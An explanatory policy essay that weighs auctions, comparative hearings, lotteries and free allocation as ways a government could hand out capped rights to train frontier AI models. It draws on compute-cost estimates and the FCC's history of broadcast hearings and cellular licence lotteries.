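# Auctions, merit review and lotteries for allocating rights to train frontier AI models

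## Why a limit on frontier training would need a rule for who may train

A government that rations something valuable also has to decide who gets it. Governments have handed out radio licences, pollution permits and fishing quotas by public hearing, lottery, formula and auction. Any government that limited the training of frontier AI models would face the same decision. These models are among the most capable of their time and take very large amounts of computing power to train. Nobody has yet had to decide who may train them, so the older cases are the main evidence on how each method would work.

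### Training runs and how to count them

*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) describes an untrained model as a set of random values with no abilities. During a training run, thousands of specialised chips process huge quantities of data and adjust those values until the model can write software or solve mathematics problems. Developers then refine the model with further training and release it. Answering users' requests, called inference, also takes computing work, but each request takes far less than a training run.

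Training compute is the number of arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations (FLOP), used to train a model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens this total to the distance a car has travelled. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, describes two ways to estimate it. One uses the number of chips, the hours they ran and the speed they reached in practice. The other uses the size of the model and of its training data. A common rule of thumb for the second method is to multiply the number of parameters (adjustable numbers in the model) by the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the data, and then by six. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would therefore need about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

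A training cap limits the total compute or the number of runs allowed in a period. Such a cap is conceivable only because chips are physical. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and share, whereas a regulator can detect large clusters of chips, measure their output and deny particular users access to them. The chip supply chain also depends on very few companies.

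It is less clear what a cap should count. Estimates of training compute usually cover only the final large run that produces a model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, roughly a tenth of it on the final runs of released models. They found shares of about 12% for Z.ai and 23% for MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. A cap on final runs would not cover most of this spending, while a cap on all of it would require a regulator to monitor a company's daily research. The European Union's AI Act takes a middle course, counting fine-tuning and synthetic data along with the main run.

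Training compute is also becoming a less reliable guide to what a model can do. Erben and colleagues note that developers now get large gains from letting models reason for longer when they answer, and from other techniques outside the original training phase. They still regard training compute as the best proxy available before a model's release. Companies would fight harder over compute accounts under a cap than under a reporting rule, because every uncounted operation would be worth money instead of just sparing them some paperwork.

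### Who trains frontier models, and at what cost

In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates the computing power used by five leading frontier developers in December 2025. The estimates include research, training and inference, and are measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

| Developer | Compute in use (H100 equivalents) | Share of the five |
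|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 10% |

These figures are medians with wide margins. Google DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from about 1 million to 2.5 million. These five would also not be the only applicants for a training right, a permission to use part of a training cap. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, from a dozen developers including Mistral in France and ByteDance and Huawei in China. Who applied would depend on where a government set the threshold, and any fixed threshold goes out of date. The first model above 10^26 FLOP appeared in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected about 30 of them by the start of 2027.

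The cost of a run follows from its FLOP count. Denain and Wu use this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice, and 3,600 converts seconds to hours. A run of 10^26 FLOP on chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, at 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, needs about 112 million chip-hours and costs about $225 million. These inputs are all within the ranges they use.

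Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in July 2025, took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, frontier training compute grows fivefold a year and the cost of training grows 3.5-fold. If costs have followed that trend since Grok 4, a leading run at the end of 2026 would cost nearly $3 billion. This is an extrapolation rather than a disclosed cost, and it may be too high because xAI's runs were large for their date.

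Company budgets are much larger than the cost of a single training run. Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) covers the company's longer-term plans. Anthropic also agreed to rent the Colossus 1 data centre and part of its successor from its rival xAI for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Companies that spend on this scale could plainly bid billions for the right to train. Their spending doesn't show how much they would bid, because a developer would pay for permission out of the profit it expected after paying for the chips, and outsiders cannot observe that figure.

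### A licence for everyone who passes, or a share of a limited total

As of December 2026, no government appears to cap frontier training or sell the right to do it. Laws that mention training compute use it as a threshold that triggers duties. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as potentially posing "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, but may train any number of such models. Amendments in 2026 left the main obligations for these models generally unchanged, according to a guide by the law firm CMS (2026). In the United States, President Biden set a reporting threshold by executive order in 2023, which President Trump revoked. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which also set a threshold, but the governor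 vetoed it. Bills for federal licensing have not been enacted, and plans for a capped, tradable supply of compute have not been implemented.

Licensing would go further than a threshold, but it need not ration anything. In the scheme Smith outlines, a regulator might require separate licences for a data centre, for training a model and for releasing it. Each licence would depend on conditions such as protecting the model against theft or testing it for dangerous capabilities. These are qualifying licences, which go to every applicant that meets the standard, so the regulator has no reason to compare applicants with each other.

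A cap changes that. If the total is 10^27 FLOP a year and qualified developers ask for three times as much, the government cannot use a safety standard to decide who gets less than they asked for, because all of them have met it. It then needs an auction, a merit review, a lottery or free allocation. In practice, the two kinds of permission can be hard to tell apart. A regulator with too few staff, or a standard that only the largest companies can afford to meet, would make qualifying licences scarce even if nobody had decided on a limit. Access would then be rationed through delay and legal budgets. Smith warns that overbroad rules could lock in the dominance of a few powerful companies.

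### Four ways to hand out a scarce right

In an auction, applicants bid money and the highest bids win. The easiest version to follow is a rising-price sale of a single right. Each bidder stays in until the price passes what the right is worth to it, so the right goes to the bidder that values it most, at roughly the price the runner-up would have paid. The government does not have to estimate any company's profits, but it must decide how much to sell, who may bid, and whether to set a reserve price, the lowest price it will accept for a right.

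In a merit review, officials choose among rival applicants by judging their plans and records. This method is known as a comparative hearing in American law, and European telecoms regulators have called it a beauty contest. It is the only one of the four methods in which the choice between two acceptable applicants can depend directly on safety. It also demands the most of officials, who must decide how much weight to give a strong security plan against, say, a promise of cheap access for universities, and then defend the ranking against a losing applicant with billions at stake. Applicants will promise whatever scores well, so the value of the review depends on how well those promises are later enforced.

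A lottery gives each eligible applicant a chance in a random draw. It is quick and needs no judgement beyond eligibility. Its weakness is that a cheap ticket for a valuable right attracts applicants with no intention of training anything. With n entrants, a ticket for a right worth V is worth V/n, and people will keep entering until that value falls to the cost of an entry. If the rules let winners resell the right, a winner who doesn't want to train a model sells it to a developer. The right may then go to the same developer that would have won an auction, but later, and with the winner receiving the money instead of the treasury.

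Free allocation, or grandfathering, divides the rights by formula, usually in proportion to past use. If the formula used the five developers' compute in December 2025, OpenAI would get 28% of the cap, SpaceXAI 10% and a newcomer nothing. Established companies resist this method least, which is a large part of its appeal to a government that needs their cooperation. But it rewards whoever used the most compute before the cut-off date, so every developer that heard a cap was coming would have a reason to train more before then.

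### What a government might want from the rule

Safety screening is the most obvious aim and the hardest to measure. A government could measure it by the share of rights that goes to developers who passed an independent assessment, or by the rate of serious incidents, such as the theft of a model, per training run. The worst incidents are hopefully rare, so a government would have little data for years and would have to rely on assessments. Smith (2024) described the science of those assessments as very much in its infancy.

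Concentration is easier to measure. The standard index adds up the squares of the percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and five equal firms score 2,000. The shares in the table above give about 2,220. That figure covers only the five in the table, which Epoch AI estimates together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A method should be judged by how the index changes between the first award and some years of resale, and by whether any newcomer gets in. Without a holding limit (a cap on the share of all rights that one owner may hold), resale could concentrate rights that were first awarded evenly.

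Public revenue is more usefully measured as the fraction of the rights' value that the government collects than as a sum of money. If holders can resell their rights, the resale price shows what the public gave up. Raising revenue also conflicts with limiting concentration, because a right is worth more to a company that expects fewer competitors. Part of a bid may be foreclosure value, the profit from keeping a rival out. A treasury that cared only about revenue would therefore want to sell the whole cap to one developer.

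### Private value and external harm

The argument for auctions, that the right goes to whoever can make the most of it, leaves out the effects of frontier training on others. Suppose applicant i expects a private value vᵢ from a training right, and its training would cause others an expected harm hᵢ that it does not pay for. Benefits to others that it cannot charge for count as negative harm. An auction gives the right to the applicant with the highest v, but society as a whole does best when the right goes to the applicant with the highest v − h.

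Suppose applicant 1 outbids applicant 2. The auction has picked the wrong one exactly when

h₁ − h₂ > v₁ − v₂

that is, when the extra harm exceeds the extra value. The overall level of harm drops out. If every applicant would do the same damage, however great, the auction still ranks them correctly, and the damage is an argument for a smaller cap rather than for another method. An auction also does well if harm is small, since the differences must then be small too.

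It does well, again, if developers already pay for the harm, through liability or a tax. Say each bears a fraction λ of it and so bids v − λh. Applicant 1 now wins wrongly only if

λ(h₁ − h₂) < v₁ − v₂ < h₁ − h₂

and the gap between the two ends closes as λ approaches one. For ordinary damage a court could bring λ close to one. For a catastrophe it could not, because no company can pay out more than it owns.

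The remaining factor is how h varies with v. Suppose that on average h = a + bv, so that v − h = (1 − b)v − a. If b is negative, high bidders are also safer, and the auction screens for safety on its own. If b is between zero and one, high bidders do more harm but are still the better choice on average. The auction tends to select the wrong developer only if b exceeds one. A critic of auctions must therefore show that harm rises by more than a dollar for each dollar of value, not just that the most valuable runs are the most dangerous. With risks this large, that condition may be easy to meet. An extra one-in-a-thousand chance of a $10 trillion disaster adds $10 billion to expected harm, about what Anthropic spent on compute in a single quarter.

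There are good reasons to expect v and h to rise together. Both depend on capability, since a model that does more paid work for chemists or programmers may also do more for someone building a weapon or breaking into a network. Caution takes time, so a developer that skips tests may expect higher profits, and one that thinks the dangers are exaggerated will not lower its bid to account for them. Competition strengthens the link between v and h. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing for Anthropic's share offering as describing a core business plan of using AI to improve AI, with a warning that the company will lose to rivals if it fails. He also reads the filing as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone. If he is right, the use of a training right that developers would pay most for is also one of the uses that most worry safety researchers.

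On the other hand, there are some reasons to expect large developers to take more care than small ones. A company with a large business has more to lose from a disaster, and more assets for a court to seize. Security teams and testing are largely fixed costs, which a large developer can spread over more revenue. Business customers also pay for models that behave predictably.

The correlation between a run's value (v) and its harm (h) depends on which developers are competing. Between a very large run and a modest one, the difference in capability probably dominates, so value and harm rise together. Among five developers planning runs of similar size, harm differs mostly because of how well each guards and tests its models, and the correlation could be positive or negative. Bids cannot settle which it is, since they carry information about v and almost none about h, so a government would have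 to carry out inspections to learn h.

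## Comparative hearings for American broadcasting and mobile phone licences

From 1927 to 1981, American regulators could choose between rivals for a radio frequency only by holding a comparative hearing to decide whose station would best serve the public. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which took over this work in 1934, used hearings for radio and television stations and then for the first mobile phone networks. Winners paid nothing for their licences. In *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users*, Hazlett (1998) describes a bargain in which broadcasters received free licences in exchange for committing to serve the public interest.

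### One contest, from application to appeal

The FCC has described the comparative hearing as a quasi-judicial process, and it did resemble a lawsuit. Judge Stephen Williams (1993), in *Susan M. Bechtel, Petitioner, v. Federal Communications Commission, Respondent*, traced all the stages of one contest, in which four applicants sought a single permit to build an FM radio station in Selbyville, Delaware.

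In such a case, the FCC first designated the applications for hearing in an order that joined them in a single proceeding and listed the questions on which the applicants had to offer evidence. In one television contest, a 1954 order covered six applicants and listed their experience, management plans and programmes. The hearing then examined about 13 factors, including local residence, civic activity and studio equipment, according to *Massachusetts Bay Telecasters, Inc. v. Fed. Commc'ns Comm'n* (1958), a decision of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears most challenges to FCC decisions.

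An administrative law judge, who conducts trials inside an agency, then took the evidence and chose a winner. In the Selbyville case, the judge picked Anchor Broadcasting in 1989. Susan Bechtel was the only applicant who had not proposed that the station's owners also manage it. Neither the judge nor the agency's Review Board, which considered the case next, had the authority to set aside the FCC's preference for owner-managers. The commissioners had that authority but declined to discuss Bechtel's objection. In 1992 the D.C. Circuit ordered them to answer it. They reaffirmed the award, and Bechtel appealed again. She won in 1993, but only the right to another proceeding, so four years after the first decision nobody had a secure right to the frequency.

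### Why the FCC had to hear rivals together

Justice Douglas's opinion in *Ashbacker Radio Corp. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1945) barred the FCC from avoiding comparative hearings by granting the application that looked better on paper. Fetzer Broadcasting applied in March 1944 to open a station in Grand Rapids, Michigan, on 1230 kilocycles. Two months later Ashbacker asked to move its station in Muskegon to the same frequency. The FCC found that the two stations would cause each other "intolerable interference". It granted Fetzer's application without a hearing and on the same day set Ashbacker's for a hearing.

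The Communications Act allowed the FCC to grant an application without a hearing, but required it to offer one before refusing. Justice Douglas reasoned that granting one of two mutually exclusive applications in effect refuses the other, so the FCC had to hear both applicants before choosing. Otherwise, Ashbacker's hearing would have come after the frequency was licensed, and it would have had to dislodge the licensee instead of competing for an open channel. Justice Frankfurter dissented, arguing that the FCC had already compared the two applications and that the procedures of a private lawsuit might not suit the task Congress had given it, which was to find the public interest.

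The ruling rested on the wording of a statute, so Congress could have provided for something simpler. A law on frontier training could create the same problem. While qualifying licences are uncapped, promising a hearing to every refused applicant places little burden on the regulator. If a cap were added later, each licence granted would take a place that another developer wanted, and the same promise could entitle all of them to a joint hearing.

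### The 1965 criteria and the applicants they produced

The FCC gathered its criteria into a policy statement in 1965. As Judge J. Skelly Wright summarised it in a 1971 ruling, the statement had two aims: the best practicable service to the public, and the widest spread of control over the mass media. To predict service, the FCC would look at:

- full-time participation by the owners in running the station
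- the proposed programmes
- the applicant's past broadcasting record
- efficient use of the frequency
- character

The FCC applied the statement even to contests already under way. In one that it had designated for hearing in 1964, the criteria changed after the hearing had begun.

Owner participation, which the FCC called "integration" of ownership and management, came to outweigh most of the rest. By the late 1980s the agency scored it with a formula:

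score = 10,000 × ownership share × (weekly hours ÷ 40)²

The Federal Communications Commission added up the scores of all the owners who promised to work at the station. A lead of 1,250 points was a "clear" advantage, which experience and local knowledge could not overcome. A sole owner who promised 40 hours a week scored 10,000, and one who promised 37 scored about 8,560, so a promise of three more hours a week could outweigh a career in radio. In a 1983 case, an applicant whose owner had 31 years of broadcasting experience lost to one whose principals had none.

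Applicants reorganised themselves to meet the FCC's criteria. The FCC measured ownership by voting power, so passive investors could supply the money while a nominal owner earned the credit. One firm received full credit for a general partner who had paid $10 for a 10% stake. In the Selbyville contest, Williams noted, friends who owned a company together swore not to consult each other about the station. Relatives who knew broadcasting agreed not to help the beginner in charge, and wealthy retirees promised to move to Delaware and go to work. The FCC usually accepted such promises unless a rival could discredit them. In 1992 it conceded that hearings often became bogged down in subjective or trivial distinctions.

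The D.C. Circuit struck down the preference for owners who run their own stations as arbitrary and capricious, meaning that it lacked a reasoned basis. The FCC had argued that such owners have stronger incentives, take more interest and hear more about what listeners want. Judge Williams treated these claims as predictions and held that an agency must eventually check whether its predictions come true. In 28 years the FCC had collected no evidence that stations run by their owners gave better service, and it did not know how long winners kept their promises. It asked about changes only on the station's first anniversary, and after one year of operation the winner could sell to anyone, including an absentee owner. Bechtel challenged the agency to name one winner who had run a station as promised for an appreciable time, and it named none. Her proposed station would have reached 21% more people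 than Anchor's.

None of this proves that owner-managers ran worse stations, because nobody had measured the difference. Williams also argued that once applicants know which trait wins, they copy or fake it, and it stops predicting what it used to predict. This argument applies to any published criterion. If a regulator gave training rights to developers with large safety teams, many developers would soon have large safety teams, some of which would have little work to do.

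### The first mobile phone licences

The FCC tried to simplify the hearings for cellular telephone licences. It created two licences in each city, one for a local telephone company and one for an outsider. Bill Adler, the official in charge, dropped live testimony and limited the comparison to a few points, above all coverage. Gregson's *Cellular licenses*, a history based on interviews with participants, reports nearly 200 applications for the 30 largest markets. Outsiders filed 141 of them, according to the FCC. Some applications filled five notebooks, each three inches thick. One company that applied in all 30 markets sent 240 cartons of binders, and the paper broke shelves at the agency. By some estimates, the process cost applicants several hundred thousand dollars.

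The communications lawyers Tollin and Kirk, in *The Comparative Renewal Process*, give average times for the hearings in these 30 markets:

| Stage reached | Days since filing | Days since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| FCC designates the case for hearing | 304 | 304 |
| Record closes | 514 | 210 |
| Judge issues a decision | 606 | 92 |
| FCC grants a construction permit | 752 | 146 |

The period before the hearing formally opened accounted for two-fifths of the total time, so shorter hearings alone could not have made the process quick. The FCC later called the process "unacceptably complex, costly, and slow".

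The comparisons often rested on small differences. Participants told Gregson that a single extra cell site had decided some markets. These are recollections from years later, but in its 1984 orders on Chicago and Pittsburgh the FCC wrote that any of the applicants could provide the service. The market studies in the binders could not have helped much either. Around that time AT&T, whose engineers had invented the technology, expected about 1 million American subscribers by 1999. There were 42 million by the end of 1996, according to *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications* (Hausman, 1997).

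Almost from the start, the FCC urged applicants to settle among themselves. Telephone companies usually did. In New York, NYNEX took 54% of a joint network, Bell Atlantic 36% and Sprint 10%. The other applicants, up to eight in a market, took longer to settle, and most of their networks opened a year or two after the telephone companies' did. Settlements spared officials from having to choose a winner, but they also made rivals into partners. A government worried about concentration in AI would hardly want the leading developers to divide a training cap that way. In May 1984, as applications for the smaller cities piled up, the FCC decided to award the remaining licences by lottery.

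### What the delay cost

Hausman puts the consumers' loss from the late arrival of mobile phones at close to $100 billion. His method starts from consumer surplus, the difference between what customers would have been willing to pay for a service and what they did pay. Using prices and subscriber numbers from the 30 largest markets between 1989 and 1993, he estimated that a 1% rise in price cut subscriptions by about 0.51%. If demand follows a straight line, the yearly surplus is roughly

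surplus = yearly spending ÷ (2 × 0.51)

With spending of about $24 billion a year, that comes to $23.5 billion, close to Hausman's lower bound of $24.2 billion. Using a curved demand line, he estimated $49.8 billion, with a standard error of $22.6 billion.

He then estimated how much consumers lost in 1983 because mobile service had not begun ten years earlier. Assuming prices 50% above those of 1994, he put the loss at $33.5 billion for that year alone, in 1994 dollars. Assuming demand was also half as strong, he put it at $16.7 billion. Rohlfs, Jackson and Kelley, who also assumed a ten-year delay, had earlier estimated the total loss at more than $86 billion, according to Kwerel and Williams, two FCC staff members. Hazlett has no comparable figure, since the $17 billion in Hazlett, Porter and Smith (2011), *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase*, is a rule-of-thumb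 estimate of the losses that later auctions averted.

The hearings caused only part of this loss. The FCC opened its inquiry in 1968 and spent most of the next decade deciding whether AT&T should have a monopoly. Hausman blames that indecision as well as the licensing procedure. Ten years is also a high estimate of the delay, since Japan started its service in 1979 and the Nordic countries in 1981, only a few years before the first American network opened in October 1983. If the hearings account for two of the ten years, they caused at most a fifth of the loss, and probably less, because the telephone companies often opened their networks while the outsiders were still in dispute. That could still be well over $10 billion, far more than the applicants spent on applications and lawyers.

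At its recent fivefold yearly growth, frontier training compute would rise about 27-fold during a 752-day delay. A plan judged on its merits at filing would be obsolete by the time of the grant, unless the cap itself had stopped the growth. Hausman could treat every month of delay as a loss because mobile phones did little harm to people who didn't use them. But delaying the training of a dangerous model also postpones the danger, so his method would overstate the loss.

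### Favouritism and the case for selling

A free licence worth millions gives applicants good reason to seek influence. In the best-known scandal, over Channel 10 in Miami, Commissioner Richard Mack resigned in 1958 after a congressional inquiry into money he had received from a lawyer linked to the winning applicant. Hazlett calls the hearings politically charged and argues that regulators had their own reasons to keep them. The Constitution restricts direct control of programmes, but a broadcaster that needs the FCC's goodwill may be careful about what it airs. Rigid scoring, such as the integration formula, leaves less room for favours but is easier to game.

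The economist Ronald Coase proposed in 1959 that the government sell frequencies instead, as Leo Herzel, then a law student, had suggested in 1951. The Fraser Institute's *Applied Transaction Cost Economics* (2023) opens with a passage in which Coase asks why officials, rather than prices, should decide whether the police, a taxi company or a broadcaster uses a frequency. The Supreme Court had reasoned in 1943 that the government must control the airwaves because they have room for a limited number of stations. Coase replied that land, labour and capital are also scarce, and that markets allocate them.

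Coase proposed dealing with interference by defining each user's rights clearly and then allowing trade. A station that suffered from a neighbour's signal could pay the neighbour to reduce its power, or buy it out. Coase also noted that stations already changed hands with their licences, so the market strongly influenced who ended up broadcasting, while the hearing decided who received a valuable asset for nothing. When he presented his ideas to the FCC, the first question was "Tell us, Professor, is this all a big joke?", according to Reason's *Ronald Coase vs. the Broadcast Monopolists*. The FCC held its first auction 35 years later. Before then, two of its own staff, Kwerel and Felker (1985), had argued that auctions would usually lead to the same final holders as the existing methods, at lower cost.

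Coase's argument applies only partly to training rights. It explains how capped compute could reach the developers that value it most. His remedy for interference is harder to apply, because it requires identifiable neighbours who can bargain with each other. A model that helped someone build a weapon could harm millions of people who had no part in the sale and no practical way to pay the developer to stop.

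### In defence of hearings

In his 1984 *Concurring Statement*, FCC Commissioner James Quello admitted that comparative hearings were wasteful, contentious and at times exasperating, but he objected to his colleagues belittling them in the Chicago and Pittsburgh cases. He argued that a hearing need only support a reasoned judgement that one applicant is likely to give better service, and that the FCC should not discard hearings before it had an alternative with similar virtues.

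One of those virtues was that officials could weigh the diversity of ownership, which a simple auction ignores. The aim was sound, but the results were poor. According to uncontested testimony in the 1971 case before Wright, racial minorities owned no more than a dozen of 7,500 broadcast licences. Character tests are a better argument for hearings. Tollin and Kirk note that established broadcasters occasionally lost their licences over basic qualifications, and cite a case about RKO General's candour. But a regulator can check whether applicants lie to it without ranking them, so a pass-or-fail test before an auction or lottery would serve the same purpose.

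The strongest argument for hearings is that the FCC had to give public reasons for its decisions, and losers could challenge them in court. Bechtel used that right to overturn a policy that had shaped radio and television, though only after it had been in force for 28 years. A losing bidder in an auction can complain that the seller broke the rules, but rarely that the wrong company won. For a technology with large external harms, that is a real loss of accountability.

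### Promises and records

The FCC found it much easier to judge what applicants had done than what they said they would do. Challengers could file rival plans when a licence came up for renewal, but according to Tollin and Kirk they virtually never won once the FCC had found that the holder had served the public well. Relying on past service made prediction easier but put newcomers at a disadvantage, because they had no record to show. If training rights followed the same pattern, the first award would matter far more than one would expect from its formal term.

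Evidence that officials can check at the time of the award helps them exclude weak applicants but does little to help them rank strong ones. Cellular applicants had to find antenna sites and produce letters of intent from landlords. All serious applicants could do this, so small differences in coverage decided the contests. Officials may then be tempted to rank strong applicants on their promises.

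A regulator can check some promises after awarding a licence. Sweden's regulator, for example, measured network coverage after the country's 2000 beauty contest, whose winners had promised more than they built. Other promises depend on a situation that may never arise. An inspector can test how well a developer protects its models today, but not whether it would abandon a billion-dollar training run if a test halfway through gave an alarming result. A government that wants that commitment can make it a condition of every training right, penalise breaches, and bind anyone who later buys the right. The FCC instead awarded points to applicants whose owners promised to manage their stations, then attached almost no consequences to breaking the promise.

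## The American mobile phone licence lotteries of the 1980s

In 1981 the FCC had to award more than 1,400 mobile phone licences, two in each of 734 markets, and persuaded Congress to let it choose winners at random. According to Hazlett, the agency, the White House and the Commerce Department had also asked Congress to allow auctions, but it refused. The FCC gave up cellular hearings in 1984 and awarded the remaining 1,408 licences by lottery.

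The *Ashbacker* ruling of 1945 had seemed to guarantee rival applicants a joint hearing. One company applied for a licence in Fresno, California, before the FCC switched from hearings to lotteries, then lost the draw and claimed a right to a hearing. In the D.C. Circuit's *Maxcell Telecom Plus, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1987), Judge Robert Bork rejected the claim. He held that *Ashbacker* only required the FCC to use the same procedure for everyone who wanted the same licence. He found that Congress had authorised lotteries to prevent excessive delay and cost.

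### From filing to grant

The D.C. Circuit's *Florida Cellular Mobil Communications Corp. v. F.C.C.* (1994) sets out the procedure. An applicant filed its papers and certified that they were complete. The FCC did not review them before the draw and barred any changes until afterwards. It then drew a winner, called the tentative selectee, and checked that one application against its rules. If the application passed, the FCC announced the winner's name, and the losers could petition it to deny the licence. A winner that survived these challenges received a construction permit, then the licence once it had met the permit's conditions.

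The FCC checked only the winner of each lottery, which saved a great deal of work but meant that errors came to light late. Florida Cellular hired a lawyer to file 125 rural applications. One of its shareholders had paid $10,000 for a 0.85% stake, then moved house without telling the company, apparently believing it was defunct. He also held a stake in a rival that had applied for the same part of Maryland as Florida Cellular, which the rules prohibited. The FCC dismissed Florida Cellular's application for that area, and the court upheld the dismissal. In four rural markets where the winner had dropped out or failed the check, the licence still had no holder in 2002, according to the FCC.

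### Nearly 400,000 applications

Gregson gives the number of applications in successive rounds. Applicants for markets 91 to 120 were the first to know, when they applied, that a lottery would decide the outcome.

| Markets, from largest to smallest | Method applicants expected | Applications |
|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | Hearing | Nearly 200 |
| 31–60 | Hearing | More than 350 |
| 61–90 | Hearing | More than 550 |
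| 91–120 | Lottery | More than 5,100 |
| Final metropolitan round (1986) | Lottery | More than 37,000 |

By the end of the rural rounds, the number of applications had reached nearly 400,000. Entry requirements did little to limit it. Applicants had to prove that they had the money and technical ability to run a network, and supply site plans for switching centres and detailed descriptions of antennas. But they could buy all of this paperwork from firms known as application mills, which prepared one set of engineering and financial documents and copied it for thousands of customers.

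One such firm, American National Cellular of Los Angeles, hired the television personality Mike Douglas to tell viewers how they could "become very rich". About 4,800 customers paid it between $5,000 and $150,000 each, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Filings Show ANC Was Warned on Cellular Ads*. In 1985, before any of those customers had won a licence, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, went to court to shut the firm down. Of the roughly $20 million the firm had grossed, about $3 million went to the engineers who wrote the applications, and more than that went to sales commissions. Over about a decade, the FTC and the federal securities regulator brought roughly 40 cases over investment frauds involving cellular and other FCC licences, against companies with combined sales of nearly $400 million.

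The FCC tightened its rules several times. In the metropolitan rounds, it let applicants hold stakes of less than 1% in their rivals. Applicants used this rule to form pools in which the winner would keep a majority of the licence and the other members, sometimes hundreds of them, would share the rest. Losers outside a pool then challenged the winner, arguing that it had hidden the real owners. For rural licences, the FCC banned partial settlements, sales before the grant, and stakes in more than one application for the same market.

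Customers of one mill, The Cellular Corporation, responded by signing "risk sharing agreements" that served the same purpose as the banned pools. An FCC judge called this "a massive scam" in 1992 and dismissed 19 of their applications. According to RCR Wireless' *FCC Grants RSA Permits Once Called Lottery Scam*, the FCC later granted all 19. It accepted that the agreements broke the rules but did not think this justified taking the licences away.

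### The cost of competing for a free licence

If a licence is worth V and an application costs c, people keep entering until the number of applicants reaches about

n = V ÷ c

and total spending on applications is n × c = V. If the licence is worth $40 million and an application costs $2,000, 20,000 people apply and together spend $40 million. Stricter paperwork does not help. If the FCC demands engineering plans that raise the cost to $20,000, only 2,000 people apply, but they still spend $40 million between them.

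A fee works differently, because the government keeps the money. With a fee F, entry stops at n = V ÷ (c + F). A fee of $18,000 on top of $2,000 of paperwork also cuts the number of applicants to 2,000, but the government collects $36 million and applicants spend only $4 million on paperwork. Kwerel and Williams report in *Moving toward a Market for Spectrum* that the actual fee was zero until 1987 and $230 by 1993. The FCC could not raise it, because Congress had fixed it by statute. Kwerel and Williams add that a fee equal to the highest bidder's valuation would leave a single applicant, just as an auction leaves a single winner, but the FCC had no good way to estimate that valuation in advance.

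In practice, applicants spent much less than the full value of the licences. Hazlett puts the waste at between $500 million and $1 billion, or roughly $1,250 to $2,500 per application, and says that the Treasury lost several times as much. The rules probably limited spending by allowing each citizen only one entry per market. Applicants also spent less because the licences looked far less valuable in 1985 than they turned out to be. Gregson (2001) reports in *McCaw's mark* that licence prices rose from less than $5 per resident of the area in the early days to $250 in 1989. Low expectations might not limit spending in a lottery for training rights, since everyone already knows how much AI developers spend.

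### Cape Cod and the resale market

The best-known winner was a dentist who drew the licence for Cape Cod, Massachusetts, and sold it a week later for $40 million. Hausman, who also estimated what the late start of mobile phones cost consumers, told the story in a television report excerpted in Catalyst House's *Lynnea Bylund Interviewed on MacNeil-Lehrer*. This is an anecdote, but the price is plausible because, at $250 per resident, it implies a market of 160,000 people, somewhat fewer than lived on Cape Cod at the time.

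Because winners could resell their licences, the lottery had little influence on who ended up running the networks. Suppose a licence is worth $44 million to one phone company, $40 million to another and nothing to a dentist who doesn't want to run a network. In a rising-price auction, the first company wins at about $40 million, which goes to the Treasury. If the dentist wins the licence in a lottery instead, the two companies bid against each other to buy it, and the first again gets it for about $40 million or a little more, but the money goes to the dentist rather than the Treasury.

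Kwerel and Williams conclude that where holders can resell licences, the way they are first awarded has little effect on who ends up owning them, and that strict technical and financial tests at the entry stage make little or no difference. The history of McCaw Cellular supports this, as scattering licences by lottery did not stop ownership from later becoming concentrated. McCaw was a small cable company whose managers flew around the country buying licences from lottery winners, including a beauty salon owner and a man who lived in a mobile home in the Oregon woods. By 1987 it had licences in 94 markets covering 37 million people, more than twice as many as its nearest competitor. AT&T, which had lost its mobile phone business when the government broke it up in 1984, later bought the whole company.

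### Delay and fragmented networks

The average wait for an outsider's licence fell from about two years under hearings to a little over one year under lotteries, but the FCC needed more than six years to hold all the draws. At first the FCC required winners to build a network before selling their licences, but few knew how to build one. McCaw supplied the money and expertise in exchange for a share, and later bought out the rest. It also fought the rule, and eventually won a decision that let winners sell at once.

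Buying from many small owners is also slow because of what Kwerel and Strack (2001), in *Auctioning Spectrum Rights*, call the holdout problem. A company that needs many licences to complete a network has to deal with each owner, and any of them can hold out for more money. One winner in the South told McCaw's negotiator that he expected $100,000. The negotiator offered him $700,000, partly because he feared a lawsuit if he paid only $100,000. Others in the same group then demanded almost twice as much as he had offered, and the negotiator walked away, leaving them with minority stakes.

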